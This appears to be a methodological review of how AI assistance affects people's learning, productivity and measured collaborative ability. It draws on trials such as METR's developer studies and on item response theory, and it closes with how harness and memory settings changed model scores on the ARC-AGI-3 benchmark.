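Much of the variation in results seems to depend on whether people have the AI do the work or explain it. Three of the trials grouped participants by how they had used AI, and the table shows how these groups later performed without it.

| Trial | Had AI do the work | Asked for hints or explanations | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment (problems solved) | 65% | 76% | 77% |
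| Shen and Tamkin (quiz score) | 39% | 65% | 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes (test a week later, relative to control) | −0.24 SD | +0.24 SD | 0 |

Shen and Tamkin's figures come from very small groups, with four people who only pasted in generated code and seven who only asked conceptual questions. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, just 9% of people using AI used it only to do the work. Graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's when they had AI, and slightly below a week later when they didn't.

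These participants chose how to use AI, so the comparisons could reflect existing differences between people rather than the effects of how they used it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had access to AI but reported never using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Leaving the AI unused is very unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the short first test didn't differ significantly.

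Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as written advice, compulsory note-taking or a tutor that withholds answers. Steering people away from ready-made answers raised later scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, people given written guidance pasted questions into the chatbot less often, but their exam scores didn't rise.

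Withholding answers isn't always necessary, however. In a second study by He and colleagues, with 240 trainees, one group saw the AI system's full assessment, including its answer, for each of the first 15 scans, then worked without it. They diagnosed 87.7% of the next 15 correctly, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. While they had the AI, they could still see the scan and had to make the diagnosis themselves, with no finished essay or program to paste in.

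Incentives may also affect whether AI helps people learn. Liu and colleagues paid the same whether or not the answers were right, and Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as possible, so it was sensible in both trials to let the AI do the work. Contractor and Reyes gave lottery tickets for correct answers, and He and colleagues rewarded the best performers. AI helped people learn in the two trials that rewarded accuracy and harmed learning in the other two. The four trials differ in too many other ways to establish the cause, and incentives can't explain why GPT Base did more harm than GPT Tutor in the same schools. But a researcher could test the idea by repeating the fractions experiment and paying for correct answers on the final problems.

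Trials can also differ from ordinary study in how long students work. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent more of it reading and less writing. At home, they might have finished early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analysed logs from a commercial mathematics platform, concluded that generative AI had reduced study time and how much students learned. That study wasn't a trial, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the declines.

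### Developers who won't work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a trial of how AI affects the time people take to do real work. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, in software projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so every developer worked both with and without it, much as in a crossover trial. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%, so a slowdown is likely but its size is very uncertain.

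The result surprised many people because earlier experiments had found large gains in speed. The setting may explain part of the difference. In Maier and colleagues' meta-analysis, AI raised programmers' productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies but by only 0.01 in open-source projects. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, while a developer in a mature project already knows the code and has to meet its standards.

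METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds people up, because many developers had become unwilling to work without it.

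Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants leave out the tasks it helps with most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours alone. AI would cut seven of them to 9 hours and the other three to 2 hours, so all ten would take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. But she is unwilling to spend 10 hours on a task AI could finish in 2, so she leaves those three out of the trial. On the remaining seven, AI saves 10%, less than a third of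 the true figure, even if the trial randomises those tasks correctly.

The most enthusiastic AI users are the most likely to decline to take part, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate the effect of AI. The same problem could affect any trial with an unassisted group, and will probably get worse as people come to rely on AI. Those who do agree to work without AI may be out of practice. If so, they would be slower in 2026 than if AI had never existed, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit of AI. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

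METR is considering several remedies. Researchers could choose the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from holding any back, but those tasks may be less like real work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Researchers could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would also stop developers from picking tasks, but even fewer would volunteer, and the trial would need many more participants because it could no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI.

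### A capable model that added little

A model's own test score may be a poor predictor of how much it helps someone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting a series of biology procedures without human guidance. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models from three companies. Such models had already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory work. Yet 5.2% of the people with models completed the main sequence of procedures, compared with 6.6% of those without.

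Only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. People with models got further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all the procedures estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical procedure as people without models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

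The result was very different when novices answered biology questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The model could supply most of the answer as text, whereas people in the laboratory also had to handle equipment, notice when something had gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. The models sometimes gave them wrong information, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model's score on written questions is therefore better evidence of how much it will help people answer such questions than of how much it will help them in a laboratory.

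### Hidden use and changing tools

A control group that secretly uses AI makes the effect of AI look smaller than it is, whether the effect is good or bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that practising with AI lowers a later unaided score by 10 points. If 90% of the AI group use it and 30% of the control group do so in secret, their averages fall by 9 and 3 points. The trial then reports a loss of only 6. In general,

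$$\text{measured difference} = (u_A - u_C) \times \text{effect of use}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_C$ are the shares of the AI group and the control group who use AI. A researcher who knows both shares can divide 6 by 0.9 − 0.3 and recover the 10 points, provided that the effect is similar for everyone and that being in one group or the other matters only through AI use. Contractor and Reyes used a version of this method to get from the effect of permission to the effect of use.

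The correction fails if people also use AI in the final test, which is meant to be unaided. This happened in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots with online workers. In the first, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to have AI used it. After a stricter warning the figure was still around 25%, and some used it for the quiz as well as the programming. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording and found no hidden use. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the laptops and the network of their internet-only group. Four of its 76 members still reported occasional use, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

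Cheating in the AI group can distort results too. In Contractor and Reyes's first session, students with AI were more likely than the others to break the rules of the test that followed. Excluding everyone who admitted it cut the estimated gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating didn't affect the smaller gain measured then.

The benefits of AI can also reach the group without it even when everyone follows the rules. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in five British secondary schools, human tutors checked messages that an AI model had drafted for pupils. The paper notes that tutors may have picked up ideas from the drafts and used them in sessions without AI, which would have made the two conditions more alike. Assigning each tutor to only one condition would avoid this but would require more tutors.

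Long trials are also harder to interpret because AI tools change before the trials end. During METR's second trial, developers increasingly used agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it impossible to measure exactly how long the original task took them. The average result of a trial with changing tools reflects a mix of tools that no one will use again in the same proportions. Researchers could fix one model version for everyone, but few people may still be using it by the time they publish. If they let the tools change, they should record which version each person used and when, and assign people to both conditions throughout the trial. If all the unassisted work came first, researchers could not separate the effect of better tools from the effect of practice.

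### What people believe about their own results

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are often wrong, although collecting them would be much cheaper than running a trial. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved 20%, although they had taken 19% longer with it. People also underreport some kinds of use. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 17% of the students who were allowed AI said it had drafted text for them, but it had done so for 29%, according to the chat logs.

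Enthusiasm isn't good evidence of learning either. In the survey of Li and colleagues' AI classes, students who said the AI had improved their experience outnumbered those who said it had worsened it by 16 to 1. But official course evaluations were no higher in those classes than in the others. The exam showed that students in the AI classes had learned more, which the survey and evaluations could not have established on their own.

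Experience with AI may make people's estimates of how much it helps them more realistic. Contractor and Reyes asked both groups how AI affected, or would have affected, their scores on the second test. Students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9. In the biology trial, people with language models came to see them as less helpful over the eight weeks, while people without them became more convinced that lacking them was a disadvantage.

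## Estimating solo and AI-assisted ability as two quantities

A trial can show how much AI helps a group on average, but an employer choosing between two applicants needs to know how well each works alone and with AI. Percentages of right answers are a poor guide if the applicants answered different questions, because someone who gets 6 out of 10 on hard questions may be better than someone who gets 8 out of 10 on easy ones. Even when the questions are equally hard, subtracting one percentage from the other combines the errors in both.

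### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions (the "items") together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability $\theta$ minus the question's difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

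This is called a logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance, or $1/(1+e^{-1})$, of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance with a question of difficulty 2. The units are log-odds, so each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates both by searching for values that fit everyone's answers. A question gets a high difficulty estimate if able people often get it wrong, and a person gets a high ability estimate if they answer such questions correctly. For this to work, the sets of questions given to different people have to overlap. More elaborate versions also allow for lucky guesses, or for some questions separating strong from weak people better than others.

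### A model with two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, give each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI:

$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \begin{cases} \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i - \beta_j) & \text{alone} \\ \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(\kappa_i - (\beta_j + \gamma_j)\big) & \text{with AI} \end{cases}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ is the logistic function from the Rasch model. Person $i$ has solo ability $\theta_i$ and collaborative ability $\kappa_i$, and the boost from AI is $\kappa_i - \theta_i$. $\beta_j$ is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and $\gamma_j$ is how much that difficulty changes when AI is available.

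Suppose a person has a solo ability of 0.5 and a collaborative ability of 1.5, and a question has a difficulty of 1, which AI lowers by 0.5. Her chance of answering correctly alone is $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(0.5 - 1)$, or 38%. With AI, it is $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(1.5 - 0.5)$, or 73%.

Collaborative ability in this equation is a person's ability when using a particular AI model, so a better model would raise it. In a second version, Riedl and Weidmann split $\kappa_i$ into one part for the person and one for the AI model, which lets them compare models by how much they help people.

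The data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used AI benchmark. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine others with a chatbot, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned people to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 questions.

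Three answers provide very little information about one person's ability, so the model also uses the whole group's results. Someone who gets all three right receives an above-average estimate, whereas the Rasch formula alone would give an infinite one.

### Two abilities, closely related

People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. After accounting for differences in ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 16, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

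A model that gives each person separate solo and AI-assisted abilities predicted unseen answers better than one that gives each person a single ability. The difference was 50.9 on a log-probability scale, about five times the standard error of 10.2. Some of this improvement may not come from a separate skill, because people differed less with AI than without it, and a single-ability model probably can't reproduce that.

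The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.34 in the whole sample, but 0.64 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.79) among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability the researchers could measure best. Even if the correlation were 0.79, solo ability would leave 38% of the variation in collaborative ability unexplained ($1 - 0.79^2$).

For comparison, solo ability on one set of questions correlated 0.82 (interval 0.61 to 0.98) with solo ability on another set in the same subsample, after correction for measurement error. This interval overlaps with the one for the correlation between solo and collaborative ability. The two are probably different abilities, but more closely related than the figure of 0.34 suggests.

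People who performed worse alone gained most from AI. The variance of ability fell from 1.39 alone to 0.58 with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann describe as shrinking the skill gap by 59%. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as ability, fell by about 35%. In simulations based on their model, people with GPT-4o corrected about 70% of the answers they would have got wrong alone, and this share was nearly the same for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds. The weakest third may have gained most because they had more wrong answers to correct.

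### Did people just copy the AI?

If the AI already had the right answer and the person adopted it, the gain is substitution. Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for gains that come from the person and the AI working together, which includes knowing when to trust the AI. A person who accepts the AI's answer for good reasons therefore also contributes to synergy.

If people had only copied the AI model's answers, adjusting for how often the model got each question right on its own should have removed most of the differences in how much people gained from using it. The adjustment reduced the standard deviation of those differences by only 27%. On questions the AI usually got wrong on its own, people still did better with it than without it, by 0.80 log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of a right answer into 69%. On questions it usually got right, the gain was 1.40 log-odds, enough to turn 50%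 into 80%. People who gained more on one kind of question also tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80.

A third test used people who had answered each question alone before consulting the AI. When the person and the AI disagreed, someone who kept her own answer 60% of the time regardless of who was right would keep 60% of her right answers and adopt 40% of the AI's right answers, for a total of 100%. In the data, the two figures added up to 147%, so people seemed to have some sense of which answer was better.

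All three tests depend on knowing which questions the AI could answer, and the measure Riedl and Weidmann used for this is doubtful. It comes from runs in which the model had to reply with a single letter, A to D, and so couldn't write out its reasoning. The people in the study were chatting with a model that could. Chang and colleagues also tested the models with free replies, which produced much better results. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% with letters only and 85% with free replies. The table shows their results averaged over all 396 questions.

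| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, free reply | 87% | 64% |
| People with the model | 78% | 71% |

People using GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone only when the model had to answer with a letter. When it could reply freely, GPT-4o alone outperformed people using it. The AI could therefore probably solve many of the questions it supposedly couldn't if they were asked in a chat, and people may have improved on those questions by copying its answers. People using Llama did outperform Llama alone, partly because of their greater knowledge of moral reasoning.

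Other evidence suggests that most of the gains came from the AI's answers. In one of Chang and colleagues' pilots, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of the new answers matched what the AI had given.

The best evidence of synergy comes from a further analysis in which Riedl and Weidmann did use the free replies. On questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone, people with AI scored 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) higher than they would have by always taking the answer of whichever was more likely to be right. So people and AI can sometimes solve problems that neither would usually solve alone. But this effect is far smaller than the overall gains of 16 and 24 points, most of which probably came from people getting a right answer from the AI and accepting it.

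### What good collaborators did

People needed some skill to get a right answer from the AI. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but people using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given these people the right answer in only 36% of cases. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out needed information.

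Some of this difficulty was artificial, because Chang and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, partly to stop people from simply handing the question to the AI. Everyone had to retype or rephrase it, so the study's measure of collaborative ability may partly reflect patience with typing. That would be construct-irrelevant variance if the aim is to predict how well someone works with AI in a job that allows pasting.

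Riedl and Weidmann suggest that good collaborators are better at working out what the AI knows and needs to be told. They had a language model rate people's prompts for signs of this, such as explaining the context or checking whether the AI had understood. People with higher ratings did better with AI. They also tended to do better alone, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no relationship. Because the ratings came from the prompts, they may partly measure how clearly people wrote. A separate test of social reasoning, taken before anyone used the AI, would be more convincing.

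### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann applied their approach to a second dataset, in which people saw an AI system's advice but couldn't reply to it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had collected the data for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a study of whether explanations help people use AI advice. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

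The dataset has 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. Some judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The last two columns of the table show the change from working alone, in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with advice | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
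|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

On average, people with advice outperformed both people alone and the AI. But on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without advice. There were only 20 LSAT questions, so the advantage on that test over people alone or the AI, whichever did better, might not hold for a different set.

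Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation explains the difference, since people in the chat study improved even where the AI was weak. But the two studies define a wrong AI answer differently. In the advice study, the AI counts as wrong on a question when people saw a wrong answer. In the chat study, it counts as wrong when the model usually failed the question while limited to a single letter, so the person may well have seen a right answer in the chat. A fairer comparison would sort the chats by the answer the AI actually gave. If people who received a wrong answer still did better than they would have alone, that would be good evidence that conversation helps.

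### Short tests and old models

The chat study used multiple-choice questions with one right answer and all the necessary information included, unlike much work with AI. Strong performers also had little room to improve, which exaggerates how much AI evens out ability. The equation doesn't account for guessing, although a person who knows nothing about a question with four options still has a 25% chance of getting it right.

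Most people gave only three solo answers, so estimates for individuals are very imprecise. The typical standard error of a person's solo ability was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation between people, which was 0.85. Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about the group.

In the main data, people always worked alone first and with AI second, rather than in the balanced order of a crossover trial, so some of the gains could come from practice. Riedl and Weidmann checked this using people who worked alone twice before using AI. These people did slightly worse the second time, probably because they were tired, so the main analysis may slightly understate the benefit of AI.

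The models' age is a bigger problem. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Each person also used only one of the two models, so the data can't show whether someone who works well with one model works well with another.

### When the AI is nearly always right

Suppose a candidate who can't do her part of a task sends in the AI's answer unchanged. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls the success rate of the best such low-effort strategy the AI floor, $c$. If $F$ is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, her chance of passing is

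$$P = c + (1 - c)F$$

As $c$ approaches 1, everyone passes and the question gives no information about the candidate's ability. With a floor of $c$, a question of average difficulty for the people taking it provides $(1-c)/(1+c)$ of the information it would provide without a floor. To be as precise as a test without a floor, a test needs three times as many questions if the floor is 0.5 and 39 times as many if it is 0.95.

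As models improve, differences in collaborative ability will probably almost disappear on exam questions that people can paste into a chat. Riedl and Weidmann found that collaborative ability mattered more on questions that the AI tended to get right. But people in that study had to put the question into their own words, and some failed to get an answer that the model could have given.

Switching to a more accurate AI model can also reverse the ranking of two people, even if neither of them changes. In an invented example, Ana accepts every answer the AI suggests. Ben checks the answers and corrects half of the wrong ones, but also makes 10% of the right ones wrong. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, Ana scores 70% and Ben scores 0.9 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%, or 78%. If it is wrong 2% of the time, Ana scores 98% and Ben about 89%. A person's score with one AI model can therefore be a poor guide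 to how well they will work with another.

Ben's ability to catch errors could still matter in a hospital, where one missed error can do great harm, but an ordinary test would hardly measure it. If an AI system errs once in 100 questions, there is only a 39% chance that it will make any errors on a 50-question test. Planting errors, as in Gui's sample task, solves this, but the test also needs surprising true statements so that people who reject everything don't score well.

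Collaborative ability seems more likely to last in tasks where the person knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a client wants or what has changed since the work began. Tests of this are hard to design. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, written by the developers of a commercial test of AI use, reports a trial of 16 questions on a current model in October 2026. Ten defeated a simulated candidate who pasted in the task and copied the reply. Only three of those ten also defeated every other low-effort strategy tried, such as pasting the task in pieces or passing on each new message. Nobody has yet repeated Riedl and Weidmann's study with tasks of this kind and a current model, so it is unknown whether the trait they measured will persist.

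### Why subtracting two scores is unreliable

The simpler method of subtracting a person's score on a test taken alone from her score on another taken with AI gives a poor estimate of how much AI helps that individual, even when both tests are good.

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects stable differences between people. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the reliabilities of the two tests and $c$ the correlation between their scores (no longer the AI floor). If the scores have equal variances and independent errors, then

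$$\text{reliability of the difference} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 - 2c}{2 - 2c}$$

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.6, the difference between the scores has a reliability of (1.6 − 1.2) / (2 − 1.2), or 0.5. Subtraction removes much of what the two scores share, which is mostly real ability, but leaves the errors of both tests. For tests of a given reliability, the difference becomes less reliable as the correlation between them rises.

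| Reliability of each test | Correlation between them | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The difference between solo and AI-assisted scores can be somewhat more reliable if the two scores have different variances, as they did in Riedl and Weidmann's study. The difference then mainly reflects whichever score varies more.

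Measurement errors also distort estimates of who gains most from assistance. A person who has bad luck on the solo test gets a score that is too low, so her gain looks too large. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, warned that raw gains lead to false conclusions for this reason. They described how to estimate a person's true change better by using both scores and any other relevant information, but argued that gain scores are rarely useful, even when carefully adjusted.

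Part of the pattern would remain even with perfect tests, because the boost is collaborative ability minus solo ability. If the two abilities were equally variable and unrelated, solo ability would still have a correlation of −0.71 with the boost. Riedl and Weidmann's estimate of −0.89 is therefore less striking than it looks. The smaller spread of ability with AI is better evidence that AI narrows gaps.

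A reliability of 0.5 is poor for ranking people. If an employer picks two applicants at random and scores are normally distributed, the one with the larger measured gain truly gains more from AI only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If each test has a standard deviation of 10 points, a measured gain of 15 is compatible with a true gain of about 3 to 27. Raising the reliability of the difference from 0.5 to 0.8 would require tests four times as long. Item response theory doesn't remove the problem, because a few answers provide little information about a person.

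The average gain is much more reliable than one person's gain, because individual errors largely cancel out. If 400 people took the same two tests, the standard error of the average would be about half a point. A company can therefore learn whether an AI system helps its staff on average, even if it can't tell which employees it helps most.

An employer usually doesn't need to rank people by their gains. Someone who goes from 40 to 75 with AI gains more than someone who goes from 70 to 85, but the second person scores higher both with and without AI. To choose between its two applicants, the clinic in the earlier example needed their error rates with and without AI. Applicants whose scores differ by less than the measurement error should count as tied.

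## Defining the system under test in a model evaluation

A person taking a test can remember earlier questions, but an AI model has information from earlier requests only if the software around it sends that information back. The tester therefore has to decide what to send back, along with several other settings. Without those settings, a reader who sees a model's name and a percentage can't tell which system earned the score.

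The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, run by the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize, shows how much the definition of the system under test can matter. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and later levels of a game build on what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

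The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model completes it in $a$, then

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the score for a game cannot exceed 100%. A model that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it uses extra actions, which lowers its score.

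### What the tester has to fix

One name can cover several versions of a model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 3.26% in September 2026 and a revision of it at 5.81% in October. The weights can even change during a test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry built on a pruned and heavily compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. One submission switches to further-trained weights after six hours. The entry's best score on the competition's public leaderboard was 75.56, and readers know fairly exactly what produced it because Frieder also specifies the rest of the system: OpenAI's Codex agent software, files in which the agent records the rules it has confirmed, one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access.

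The tester also sets the reasoning level and chooses the tools. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, tools such as code execution are off unless the published configuration enables them. Web search stays off because it could leak the private games. But a company could give its model tools on its own servers, where an outside tester can't see them.

The definition also needs a rule for repeated attempts. ARC Prize uses a single run. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning level, and kept the better score. This rule raises the average score even if the second setup is no better than the first. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 60 on a game half the time and 100 the other half averages 80. Rerunning the game once after every 60 and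 keeping the better score raises the average to 90.

Finally, the tester sets a budget. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. Its policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, cost about $17,000 to $50,000. Testers should therefore report what they spent as well as what the rules allowed.

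### What the model remembers

The two remaining settings, memory and scaffold, caused the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. Each time the game needs a move, the scaffold sends the model a prompt and the model replies. The model can't use anything from earlier in the game that the prompt leaves out. If the model reasons privately before it replies, the scaffold can include that reasoning in later prompts or drop it.

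Suppose a model works out on move 12 that stepping on a blue tile rotates a key, but its visible reply says only "left". If the scaffold drops the reasoning, then on move 13 the model sees the earlier grids and moves but has to work out the rule again. If the scaffold keeps the reasoning, the model can start planning. A tester could describe either setup as "the model alone". Even the first setup supplies a record of past moves, and without it the model would find it very hard to learn anything from playing.

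A second problem is that the record of a long game eventually becomes too long to send. The scaffold can drop the oldest part (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction), so the tester has to choose how the model's memory works.

ARC Prize chose a minimal interface for its official tests. ARC Prize's prompt stated that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn." So a model could keep information between turns by writing it in its reply. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%.

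### OpenAI changes two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games and 13.3% on the public ones. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that this puzzled them because the same model had finished commercial video games. When they looked at its attempts, they saw that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded all private reasoning after each action and also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

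OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, which it uses in its own products. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much output. The model spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The 38.3% shows that the original setup had hidden much of what Sol could do. But the new setup made two changes at once, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether Sol is better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set it beside that model's 30.2%. Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games, where Sol had done worse than on the public ones.

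François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he considers scaffolds made for the benchmark off limits, but thinks it is fair to use general settings that are available to any customer. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

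### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives semi-private scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000.

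| Reasoning level | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

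The Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost in every row. The gain was 36 points at the maximum reasoning level and 80 at the low level, so the adapter's effect can't be summarized in a single number. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% also come from different reasoning levels, because ARC Prize reported the best result from each harness.

The reasoning level changes the score greatly with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter, possibly because the adapter makes the test too easy. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, which left only 3.3 points to gain. More reasoning might still help with the adapter on harder games.

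Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With private reasoning switched off, it may have written more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize could check this by comparing the notes from the two runs. Chance may also have contributed, since each score comes from one run.

Many readers saw only the higher score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including its own, then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison also credits the new model with the effect of the new settings. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large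 improvement in two months.

### The November results

In November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, so its 97.72% almost certainly came from the Provider Adapter. The table also includes Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

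| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

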